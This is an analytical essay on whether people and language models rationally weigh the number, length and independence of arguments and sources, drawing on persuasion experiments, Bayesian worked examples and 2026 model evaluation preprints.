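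The involved readers responded to strong arguments as the theory requires. Their response to weak ones may also fit the theory, if they treated the arguments as a sample of what can be said for the policy. A bad reason for a policy is not in itself a reason against it, but it is evidence against the policy if bad policies attract a larger share of weak arguments than good ones do. Suppose that 60% of the arguments for a good policy are weak, compared with 80% of those for a bad one. Each weak argument drawn at random then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75. Three of them lower a credence of 0.5 that the policy is good to 0.30, and nine lower it to 0.07.

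The uninvolved readers responded only to the number of arguments. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, connect this with a rule of thumb that makes longer messages more persuasive, and add that people often notice differences in quality only when they assess the content carefully. Whether this rule is a mistake depends on how well the number of arguments predicts their quality in ordinary life. The experiment could not measure that because it paired each number with each level of quality.

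In advertising, extra claims can backfire. Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson (2014) showed people advertisements with one to six claims, such as that a shampoo makes hair cleaner. The study had 296 participants and covered cereal, shampoo, restaurants, ice cream parlours and politicians, according to Marketing Week's *For product claims, three is the magic number*. Impressions were best at three claims. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014), reports that this peak appeared only when the source had a motive to persuade, and that a fourth claim made people sceptical of all the claims. SmartCompany reports that participants who were remembering a seven-digit number did not become sceptical, so the scepticism seems to take some thought.

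Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala measured that suspicion directly. In one experiment, 369 people saw an Instagram post that gave either three or nine arguments for a brand of cold-brew coffee. Nine arguments made the person who posted them seem more expert but also more biased. People's attitudes to the coffee were slightly better after nine arguments, but their interest in trying it was the same. In another experiment, 374 people read either one or ten of the same reviewer's positive reviews of a restaurant. Ten reviews also made the reviewer seem more expert and more biased, and had no overall effect on attitudes or on interest in the restaurant. In an experiment with 969 people that varied the number of reviews from one to ten, perceived bias was already higher at two reviews than at one. Most participants (84%) had expected a reviewer to leave only one.

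A purely Bayesian reader can behave in much the same way. Suppose a post praises several features of a coffee and criticises none. An honest poster praises each feature with probability 0.9 if the coffee is good and 0.4 if it isn't, and otherwise criticises it. A paid poster praises everything. The reader begins with a credence of 0.5 that the coffee is good and a probability of 0.6 that the poster is honest. If the post praises k features, the likelihood ratio is

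(0.6 × 0.9ᵏ + 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4ᵏ + 0.4)

| Features praised | Credence that the coffee is good | Probability that the poster is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The reader's credence rises, levels off at three or four features and then falls, because an honest poster would probably have found something to criticise by then. One feature and ten persuade her almost equally, as one review and ten did in Catapano's experiment. If she were certain the poster was honest, each extra feature would raise her credence, which fits Shu and Carlson's finding that the peak at three depends on a motive to persuade.

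The model's peak does not always fall at three features. It falls at five for a reader who starts out 90% sure that the poster is honest. The human peak may not be stable either, since *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced it only among consumers who did not engage in mental imagery. The table uses invented probabilities, so it shows only that a rise and fall need not be a mistake. It also leaves out the gain in perceived expertise, which would move the peak later.

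Bergman, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*, report the same two opposing effects, with perceived intent to persuade in place of bias. They add that many arguments can clearly help or clearly hurt, depending on whether the audience values expertise more than a lack of persuasive intent. Catapano, Hussein and Tormala worked on both papers, which probably describe one project and so amount to little more than one source.

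### Weak reasons beside a strong one

A long list of arguments usually includes some weak ones. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested how weak reasons change the effect of a strong one. Participants read a fictitious post or article in favour of a project and rated the project from 1 to 5. For a railway line, the strong reason was that it would shorten the journey by half an hour, and the weak ones were fewer curves, less noise and less vibration.

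| Project (participants analysed) | Reasons added to the strong one | Strong reason alone | With the added reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre (153) | Three, meant to be weak | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Railway line (172) | Three weak | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Swimming pool (118) | Four weak | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Health check (123) | Three weak | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Health check (same study) | Three moderate | 3.56 | 4.07 |

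Participants had rated the supposedly weak reasons for the cultural centre above the middle of the strength scale, so Obermaier and Koch treat them as moderate. On that reading, moderate reasons always helped and clearly weak ones always hurt. They call the first pattern adding and the second averaging, in which people judge an argument by something like the mean strength of its reasons.

Averaging is an error on the Bayesian view. A quieter train is no reason to oppose a railway, so learning about it should leave support the same or raise it slightly. But a suspicious reader could produce both patterns without averaging. Suppose the reader thinks that a speaker who stops after one strong reason may just be brief, but that one who goes on to list minor benefits would have mentioned a second strong reason if she had one. If a good project has a second strong reason half the time and a bad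 one 20% of the time, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Adding three weak reasons with likelihood ratios of 1.1 each then lowers a credence of 0.65 to 0.61, while adding three moderate ones with ratios of 1.3 each raises it to 0.72.

The swimming pool result has a simpler explanation. The weak reasons were items of work, such as removing scratches from tiles and roofing the entrance, and the article gave a total cost of 240,000 euros. A reader who learns that some of that money will be spent on scratched tiles can reasonably like the plan less. This does not explain the railway result, because the new route made the journey smoother at no extra cost.

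Obermaier and Koch acknowledge that the weak reasons in their experiments always came before the strong one, and that participants had little stake in the projects. The reported tests are one-tailed, which makes a given difference look more significant. In the experiment on faint praise, a weak compliment after a strong one raised students' ratings of James's university application, whereas averaging would have lowered them.

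Moderate reasons do not always help, either. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2016), in *“Top 10” reasons*, studied lists that public agencies and a non-profit organisation had written to persuade people to stop smoking, vote or exercise. The lists mixed mildly strong reasons with strong ones, and in four studies the mildly strong ones made the lists less persuasive. Weaver and colleagues point out that such reasons are independent of each other, because whether smoking makes a car smell has no bearing on whether it causes lung cancer. A reader who judges the case for stopping by the average strength of its reasons is therefore making a mistake. But most readers already know that smoking causes cancer, so their ratings may reflect which reasons the list brought to mind more than anything they learned from it.

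### The same reason from several people

Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021), in *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, separated the number of messages from the number of people and arguments behind them. They showed 344 people claims on twenty topics in an imitation of Twitter. One claim was that narcissists are more political. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, read replies to it, and rated their agreement again. Four replies always took one side. They came from either one person or four, and either made four different points or reworded the same one. The other side had zero, one or four replies, depending on the participant's group.

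The balance of replies affected people's ratings most, almost twice as much as the number of distinct people. Four different arguments had no more effect than one argument in four wordings, and possibly slightly less. Ransom and colleagues scored statistical models on how well they predicted the final ratings. Adding the balance of replies to a model that used only the initial ratings improved the score by 834 points. Adding the number of people improved it by a further 61, and the number of distinct arguments by 38. They report standard errors for the scores but not for the differences between them, so it is hard to tell how reliable the last two improvements are.

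Giving weight to a repeated point can be sensible when it comes from different people. If four people make the same point, they may have reached it separately, or at least each found it convincing. But one person who makes the same point four times has given only one reason. On some trials, participants saw four such rewordings on one side and a single reply on the other. Each side had then given one reason, so if the reasons are equally strong, a Bayesian reader's credence should not change. The fitted model predicts that people move toward the side with more replies even when both sides have the same number of people and arguments. On other trials, the four rewordings faced four different arguments from four people. If each reason is right 65% of the time, a Bayesian reader's credence in the repeated side should drop from 0.5 to 0.14, but participants' ratings depended little on which side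 had repeated itself.

Ransom and colleagues partly defend their participants. To find four different arguments for a claim, they had to include weaker ones, which participants may have taken as a sign that there were no better ones. They can't rule this out because they did not measure the strength of each argument. But it would be a coincidence if the arguments' weakness cancelled the value of three new arguments almost exactly. The simpler explanation is that many participants counted replies.

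Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil studied a similar case in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). Participants read several news reports that agreed. In one condition the reports relied on separate primary sources, and in the other they all relied on the same one. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion in both conditions, even when they had just said that a consensus of separate sources was more believable.

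Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022) suggested in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* that people may have been unsure whether the separate sources were independent. In their four experiments, the illusion appeared when the sources' independence was ambiguous. When the researchers made the independence clear and compared each condition with one that had no consensus, people gave more weight to separate sources.

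Four reports that copy one source of 65% reliability justify a credence of 0.65, and four independent ones justify 0.92. But if a reader thinks there is an even chance that four differently named sources share all their data, her credence should be 0.69. That is only four percentage points higher than for copied reports, a difference few experiments could detect on a rating scale. If she puts the chance of sharing at one in ten, her credence should be 0.82, and the difference becomes easy to detect. The illusion of consensus may therefore be partly a reasonable suspicion of sources whose connections nobody has explained.

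Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann ruled out that explanation in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Their participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated signals and knew how the signals were related. In one treatment they saw independent signals. In the other they saw the first signal and, in place of each remaining signal, its average with the first.

Suppose the four signals are 100, 40, 60 and 80, with an average of 70. In the second treatment a participant sees 100, 70, 80 and 90. She can recover the second signal by doubling 70 and subtracting 100, and the other two in the same way, so she has the same information. If she just averages the figures she sees, she gets 85, because the first signal has a weight of 0.625 instead of 0.25.

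Many participants made roughly this mistake, while others came close to the correct answer. Most could do the arithmetic, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals improved their estimates considerably. This is the clearest error of the set, because the problem has a right answer and participants had everything they needed to find it. The task was numerical, though, and someone who can work out the signals behind an average may still fail to notice that two paragraphs describe the same experiment.

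### When is length a fair cue?

Persuasion researchers often treat a reader who responds to length or number as lazy. Reimer, Hertwig and Sipek (2012), in *Probabilistic Persuasion*, reject the general assumption that such shortcuts are irrational. They build on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who thought that people infer what they can't observe from cues that usually accompany it, as they infer an object's distance from the size of its image on the retina. Reimer and colleagues treat arguments as cues too. An argument is good so far as the cue it uses predicts the truth, and they measure this by the cue's ecological validity:

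validity = right predictions / (right predictions + wrong predictions)

A cue's validity is how often it picks the right case, counted over every pair in which it favours one case over the other. In one example, two politicians dispute whether Boston or Phoenix has more homelessness. One says Phoenix because it is warmer, and the other says Boston because it has rent control. Among the fifty largest American cities, the warmer of two has the higher rate 68% of the time, while a city with rent control has a higher rate than one without it 90% of the time. The rent-control argument is therefore better. If each city is equally likely beforehand to have the higher rate, a validity of 0.90 amounts to a likelihood ratio of 9.

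Reimer and colleagues do not discuss the length of messages, but their definition of validity applies to it. If the longer of two opposing arguments has the right conclusion in 60 of 100 disputes, length has a validity of 0.60 and a ratio of 1.5. A reader with no time to study either argument would do well to favour the longer one. If the longer argument is right in only 50, she learns nothing from length. The validity depends on which disputes she counts, because a rule that works for articles in scientific journals may fail for advertisements.

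One experiment gives evidence that simple cues can be more accurate than knowledge. Groups of three in Germany had to decide which of two American cities was larger. Sometimes two members knew both cities and preferred one, while the third had heard only of the other and chose it for that reason. The group chose the third member's answer in 59% of these cases. Groups that did so were right 75% of the time, compared with 62% for groups that did not. Large cities are more famous than small ones, so recognizing a city's name is a good cue to its size.

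Nobody has shown that the number of arguments is as good a cue to truth. In *Perceived Diagnosticity and Persuasibility Bias of Persuasive Features*, Garcia-Marques and Loureiro found that people see it as a sign that a claim is valid, like argument quality and expertise, but they did not test whether people are right. Another of Reimer and colleagues' experiments gives some reason for doubt. They asked 58 students to recommend a mobile phone to a customer. Of the 54 who chose the phone with the most features, 34 did not use all of its selling points. A short list of reasons may therefore mean only that the speaker prefers to give a few good ones.

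Their theory also makes the laboratory evidence harder to interpret. Petty and Cacioppo gave equal numbers of readers nine weak arguments and nine strong ones, which removed any link between number and quality that might exist outside the laboratory. Reimer and colleagues object to experiments that separate cues in this way and want researchers to sample arguments as people encounter them. Until someone does, a preference for nine weak arguments shows that the shortcut can mislead people, but not how often it does.

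### After reading the argument

Length may be a useful cue to an argument's quality, but only until the reader has assessed that quality herself, just as a diner no longer needs the queue outside a restaurant to judge the food once she has eaten there. By the chain rule, the likelihood ratio for length must be conditional on what she has already found in the argument. If length mattered only as a sign of quality, that ratio is now 1, so length should not change her credence further.

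Suppose 70% of long arguments are strong and 30% of short ones are. A strong argument has the right conclusion 65% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time. Before reading an argument, a reader should have a credence of 0.605 in its conclusion if it is long and 0.545 if it is short. After reading it, if she can tell whether it is strong, her credence should be 0.65 for a strong argument and 0.50 for a weak one, whatever its length. If she gives a strong, long argument extra credit for its length, she multiplies odds of 1.86 by 1.53 and reaches 0.74, which is nine points too high.

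The reply is weaker if her assessment is unreliable. Suppose she mistakes strong arguments for weak ones, and weak for strong, 20% of the time. A long argument that she finds weak is strong with probability 0.37, and a short one with probability 0.10. Her credence should be 0.56 after the long argument and 0.51 after the short one, so length still deserves a little weight. Length can also be evidence of something other than the quality of the reasons on the page, such as how carefully the writer searched for contrary studies.

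Petty and Cacioppo's involved readers behaved roughly as the reply recommends, because adding more arguments stopped helping when the arguments were weak, but Ransom and colleagues' participants did not. They had to click on every reply, and their timings fitted normal reading speeds of 175 to 300 words a minute. At those speeds, an average-length reply takes four to seven seconds to read, which is long enough to see which side it takes but perhaps not to notice that it repeats the previous reply's point.

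## Do language models count reasons or weigh them?

The people in those experiments often moved towards the side with more replies, even when the replies repeated one another. Language models face the same problem when they summarise search results or check a claim against several documents, because many documents copy each other. In 2026 several groups tested whether models make the same mistake. All the model studies in this section are preprints, and most use factual questions, where it is easier to say how much each report should count.

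### Two sources, six reports

Shao and colleagues used their model of overlapping reports to test language models. They generated 2,976 imaginary worlds, 744 at each of four dependence levels from 0 (independent reports) to 1 (copies). In every world, two sources each give three reports on the same claim, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt states the prior, which reports share a source, how often a source is right, and how often a report garbles what the source found. The language model replies with a probability, which the researchers compare with the exact answer.

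The table gives the weight that each model assigned to three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports.

| | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.177 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 |

Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 worlds. Haiku's weight at a dependence level of 0.3 would take a reader from 0.5 to 0.84, where the correct credence is 0.74. It gave three perfect copies a weight of 2.9, almost as if they were three separate reports. But it also gave three independent reports a weight of 3.9, so it overreacts to agreement in general, and double counting explains only part of its error. Luna hardly reacted at all, and more than half of its answers simply repeated the prior.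 (The weights for Haiku and Luna are rough summaries, because their answers fit no single weight well.)

Opus and Sol could reason at a low setting before they answered, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off. The gap may therefore have more to do with the chance to work through the arithmetic than with how the models treat evidence. A later run is consistent with this explanation. When the prompt told Haiku not to show any working, the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact one fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

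Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, answered a slightly different prompt and gave three copies of a report weights of 3.4 and 5.5, respectively, instead of 1. Opus and Sol handled copies correctly even when the wording changed. Their answers after a copy and after a paraphrase of the same report differed by at most 0.0006, and a new report shifted their answers by the right amount.

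This shows skill at a probability problem that supplies every number, but real documents don't state their dependence level. In a follow-up on 998 of the worlds, Shao and colleagues withheld the source's reliability, the garbling rate and the dependence level, and described the dependence with one of four verbal grades. Opus came within 0.001 of the original answer in 319 worlds and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. The misses weren't errors, because the prompt no longer contained the information needed to calculate that answer. Opus's weight for three agreeing reports at a dependence level of 0.3 rose to 1.86, which takes a reader from 0.5 to 0.76 instead of 0.74. Opus and Sol still discounted agreement more when the wording implied more dependence, but there was no reliable sign that Haiku and Luna did. Even in this version, the overlap was stated in the prompt, so no model had to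 discover it.

### Telling a model to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, treat it as right 65% of the time and ignore the others. At a dependence level of 0, reports err independently even when they come from the same source. If six such reports from two sources all favour the claim, a reader who starts at a credence of 0.5 should reach 0.98. If she follows the instruction, she uses only two of the reports and reaches 0.78.

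Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 worlds at this level. Their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, which is a typical error of 21 percentage points. Here are the typical errors in percentage points at each level:

| Dependence level | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, with instruction | Opus and Sol, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
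| 0.6 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 18 | 3 | 0 |

The last column shows the error from the rule itself, which falls to zero as the reports become copies. Opus and Sol had almost no error to remove, so the instruction could only make them less accurate. Haiku's own error grows with dependence, so the instruction starts to help at a dependence somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

Luna's typical error at independence fell from 28 points to 25, although it gave the rule's answer in only 165 of the 744 worlds. In 164 of those 165, the rule's answer was the same as the prior, which Luna tended to repeat anyway. The instruction seems to have moved Luna away from the prior in some of the other worlds without making it apply the rule. Ranking the four models only by how well they followed the instruction would have given the wrong order at this level, because the two that followed it perfectly lost the most accuracy.

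A gentler note did less harm. It said that copies and rewordings add nothing, that different original reports from one source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. Opus and Sol still gave exact answers, but the note reduced Haiku's squared error on perfect copies by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the blunt instruction.

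Shao and colleagues also cite *Copies or Sources?*, a 2026 preprint by Gao, Li and colleagues, which compares models' answers with exact probabilities when documents either copy one another or report readings from independent sensors. Telling a model where the documents came from could reduce the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. A report that is right 65% of the time adds 0.62, so the loss is at most a fifth of that. The error is small but of the same kind, because a warning about copies also weakens evidence that is not a copy.

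### Reprinted news

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested models on something closer to ordinary reading. They showed four models one or more news reports of each of 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, and asked whether the claim was true. The models could not have known anything about these people, and they accepted true claims about other invented people at nearly the same rates. Each model is small or more than a year old. The table shows the share of the false claims that each one accepted.

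| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, note that they are one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For Llama and phi4, two reprints of the same text under other newspapers' names turned most rejections into acceptances. The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of reports. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. A different outlet's name is some evidence of a separate source, so a small increase in acceptance would be reasonable without further information. The note removes that justification, but including it did not significantly change either model's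 answers.

True-or-false answers can exaggerate how much a model's credence has changed, because a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Metales and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding "unsure" as an option. With that option, phi4 called 33% of the claims true after one report and 96% after three copies. These answers still don't show what the model's credences were.

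According to the theory, three reprints known to come from one source should count the same as one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report, but none after three reprints with a note that they shared a source. After the reprints with the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people. The note gives no reason to trust the story less than a single report, but it may suggest one, since people seldom point out that a story has only one source unless they doubt it. A table listing each report's original source, without comment, had nearly the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

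Notes could lower Gemini Pro's belief even when they fitted the evidence poorly. Its acceptance fell from 100% to 36% when a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story. A false note that three identical copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treats the note as a warning and does not count sources.

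Removing the copies before the model sees them worked better than describing them. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which models decided which claims another model should learn. When the researchers showed the models only the earliest report from each group of near-copies, the share of copied lies the models accepted fell by 0.10 to 0.24, and the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 0.042.

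The method depends on finding the copies. A detector that compares runs of five words found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten in its own words. Names and numbers are a better clue, because a rewrite usually keeps those of the original, while a separate reporter finds new ones. Metales and colleagues flagged an article as a copy if less than 40% of its names, figures and quotations were new. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. It caught only 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It could just as easily fail to flag two paragraphs about the same perch experiment.

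### The same words in one record or four

Models can also give the same text different weight depending on how it is divided. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models 160 words supporting one side of a debate claim or of a contentious question that people ask online. They presented the words as either one record or four records of 40 words, and measured the probability of the supported answer against a fixed alternative.

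Dividing the words of one document into four records raised that probability by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging the words of four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. To check that the layout of the prompt was not responsible, the researchers kept the number of slots, headings and tokens (the word fragments that models process) the same in both versions. The effect kept its direction in all 16 comparisons.

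To measure the effect of the extra content, they also compared the 160-word record with one containing only 40 of its words. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, splitting the text into four pieces moved the answer more than quadrupling its length did. For Mistral-7B on the debate claims, the extra 120 words added 19 points and the splitting added 33.

The models may have taken separate records as a sign of separate sources, which is often true of search results. But whoever prepares the text decides where to split it, and splitting it adds no evidence. Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by source before the model sees them, removing exact copies and keeping whatever each record adds. This avoids the loss that count-once instructions cause, as long as the sources are identified correctly.

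### Recognising overlap without discounting it

These failures could mean that the models didn't notice the overlap. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models notice overlap and whether they discount overlapping evidence. Medical papers can overlap because researchers often publish several on one trial. In one example, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the starting evidence was the first paper on a trial called STRIVE. A model then saw a later analysis of STRIVE and a paper on a separate trial, ARISE, and had to pick out the independent one. In a different conversation, it saw the starting evidence with one of the two papers added, judged the claim, and reported whether the added paper was independent corroboration.

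GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all ten attempts for each of three drugs. It also marked the later paper on the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each drug. It correctly handled simpler repetition, including exact repeats and unchanged evidence, in all 45 attempts.

In two further medical cases, GPT-5.5 gave the same-trial paper too much credit in four of five attempts each, but it never did so once the prompt included trial identifiers and an instruction to combine the evidence by trial. It still credited the independent trial every time, which it did not always do under the cruder instruction to use one report from each source. The small models Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B still made the error in every attempt.

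The evidence covers few cases. Krishna and colleagues tested 14 sets of clinical evidence, and only five of them isolate the question of shared trials. Running one case five times shows how stable the model's answer is, but it doesn't add cases. They also recorded the label the model gave rather than its credence. A later analysis can properly raise confidence in a claim by adding detail, so the model could call it independent and still have given it roughly the right weight.

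Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran a similar comparison on 13 models. In their main test, two sources disagree about a fact. One was right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of its last eight. Taken at face value, these records give the better source's report a likelihood ratio of 7 and the other's a ratio of 1, so a reader with no other information should have a credence of 0.875 in the better source's version. If the sources exchange records, the reader should favor the other version. Zhang and colleagues asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which version it supported. Another test varied whether agreeing reports came from one original observation or from several. The last two columns show how far each change shifted the models' choices, in percentage points.

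| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice because of it, while GPT-6 Sol always did. These results concern reliability, and the first column does not show whether the models recognised overlap.

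A choice between two versions also shows only which one the model favors, not by how much. GPT-6 Sol may have ignored separate observations because something else had already settled its choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared two speakers who passed on the same observation with two who passed on one each, its choices shifted by 42 points. In the same tests, Qwen3.5-27B responded mainly to the evidence rather than the number of speakers when the prompt spelled out who had observed what. Its choices shifted by 2 points when a report was repeated, 6 when a second speaker passed on the same observation, and 59 when there was a separate observation.

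Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the information they could identify. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about the sources just before the question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Organising those facts by source made no clear difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still did not use the records, although the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports shared an origin.

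Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a wider gap between how models check an answer and how they use it. They gave models a problem with a proposed answer and, in separate trials, asked them to check the answer or solve the problem. On logic problems, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of the proposed answers when solving that they had correctly rejected when checking.

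A model that identifies a problem with the evidence may therefore still not allow for it, and models differ in how much more help they need. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol needed only a statement of the dependence. GPT-5.5 was given the trial names but discounted the second paper only after an instruction to group papers by trial. Gemini 2.5 Pro discounted reprints as soon as the prompt said what they were, but discounted them too much. Llama 3.2, phi4, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B kept overcounting after similar help.

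Model size and age are probably not the whole explanation, because Haiku 5.5 is recent and still gave perfect copies nearly triple weight. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation either, since GPT-5.5 made its mistakes with reasoning switched on. The comparison across studies is rough because each group tested different models on different tasks, and only Shao and colleagues asked for a probability that they could compare with an exact one.

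### How much does the prior count?

Even a model that counted every source correctly could end with the wrong credence if it mishandled its prior. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed a sender who designs a test, must report its result honestly and wants a receiver to act. Suppose a shopper buys eggs only if her credence that the farm treats its hens well is at least 0.5, and that she starts at 0.3. A farmers' association designs a certificate that every good farm and three in seven bad farms receive. A certificate should raise her credence to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, so she buys. She buys in 60% of cases, twice as often as the farm is good, although she has made no mistake.

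*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to act as a Bayesian receiver, revising its belief by Bayes' rule and then choosing the action with the highest expected value. The prompt supplies the rule, so a correct answer, like Opus's and Sol's success with six reports, would be evidence that a model can do the calculation, but not that it does so unprompted when it reads an argument.

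Kawada and Kellis measured what models do without such a rule. They first recorded how probable each possible answer was to a model, and then showed it a proposed answer from a tool or a user. In their formula, the final log-odds between two answers are

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the evidence

A reader who follows Bayes' rule has a w of exactly 1. On arithmetic problems, all nine models tested had a w between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave too little weight to what they had already worked out.

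Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in its own answer and 0.2 in a rival, and a tool proposes the rival with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds on the model's own answer should fall from 4 to 4/3, which leaves its credence at 0.57. If the weight w on its prior odds is 0.4, those odds shrink from 4 to 1.74 before the model counts the evidence. The evidence then lowers them to 0.58, a credence of 0.37, so the model switches to the rival when it should only have become less confident. Models gave their own answers more weight when a user proposed the rival value than when a tool proposed the same value.

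Luna made the opposite mistake with the six reports, moving only about 28% as far from its prior as it should have. But its prior was a number in the prompt, while Kawada and Kellis measured the model's own leanings, so the two results don't conflict. Well-known facts also held up better than invented ones in the news experiment. After seeing three copies of a claim, phi4 accepted it 24% of the time if it contradicted a fact the model knew, compared with 90% if it was about an invented person. But phi4 also accepted only 20% of true updates to what it knew.

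In Kawada and Kellis's trials, the order in which evidence arrived also changed the result, although by the chain rule it should not affect the final credence. The same evidence could improve the answers of weaker models and worsen those of stronger ones. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who updates by Bayes' rule can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. A strong model that gets worse on average when shown a tool's output is therefore giving that output too much weight, even if it never counts the same output twice.

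## What separates a rational response to elaboration from a length bias in a model's moral judgment?

When two versions of an argument have the same content, the longer one should change a reader's credence only because its length is evidence about the arguer or because it clears up a misreading. Any other change, up or down, is length bias. Double-counting sources is a different error, since a model can do it in a short text as easily as in a long one.

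### Five ways to add 360 words

A researcher can turn this criterion into a test by writing the versions herself. Suppose the forty-word case against battery cages gives one reason, of a kind that is right 65% of the time, so a judge who starts at 0.5 should move to 0.65. She then adds 360 words in five different ways and compares the judge's credence with the credence each version justifies. The last two columns describe faulty judges.

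| What the extra 360 words do | Log-odds they should add | Fair judge | Judge that also credits length | Judge that ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the same reason | 0 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Give a new independent reason | +0.62 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Give a reason that partly rests on the first | +0.33 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Answer an objection | +0.47 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Give an equally good reason for the other side | −0.62 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

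The third row uses a dependence level of 0.3. In the fourth, a reply fully answers an objection that accounts for three eighths of the judge's doubt, as in the pecking example. The judge that credits length weighs the content correctly but also adds 0.77 to the log-odds of whichever side the extra words support.

That figure comes from the first row. A credence of 0.80 means odds of 4, or log-odds of 1.39, while the reason justifies a log-odds of only 0.62. The excess is 0.77, so a model that moves to 0.80 has updated as if the argument contained about 1.2 more such reasons than it does.

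The first row does not distinguish a fair judge from one that ignores everything after the fortieth word, because both stay at 0.65, but the second row does. Comparing the two rows also shows what a judge gets wrong. The versions in both rows are four hundred words long, so any credit for length cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. For the judge that credits length, the difference is 0.62, exactly what the new reason is worth, so its only fault is crediting length. A researcher who had compared only the short version with the two-reason version would have concluded that this judge overrated the reason.

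Lengthening both sides equally hides a length bias, because the effects cancel. If each side has one reason and four hundred words, even a model that favours longer arguments stays at 0.5. Researchers should therefore pad each side separately. A pure length bias will move the model equally far in each direction. If padding the case against cages moves the model by fifteen points and padding the case for them does nothing, the model favours the conclusion that cages are wrong, and the added length only triggers that bias.

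She should also ask for a credence, since a yes-or-no question would miss a move from 0.65 to 0.80.

### How much can length show about the arguer?

A long case can be a sign of a careful writer, but on the following figures that would not justify the judge's credence of 0.80. Suppose careful writers' reasons are right 75% of the time and careless writers' reasons 55%, and the judge initially assigns equal probability to each kind of writer. The average is 65%, as before. If a long case is four times as likely to come from a careful writer as from a careless one, the judge's credence that cages are wrong should rise from 0.65 to 0.71. Even certainty that the writer was careful would justify only 0.75.

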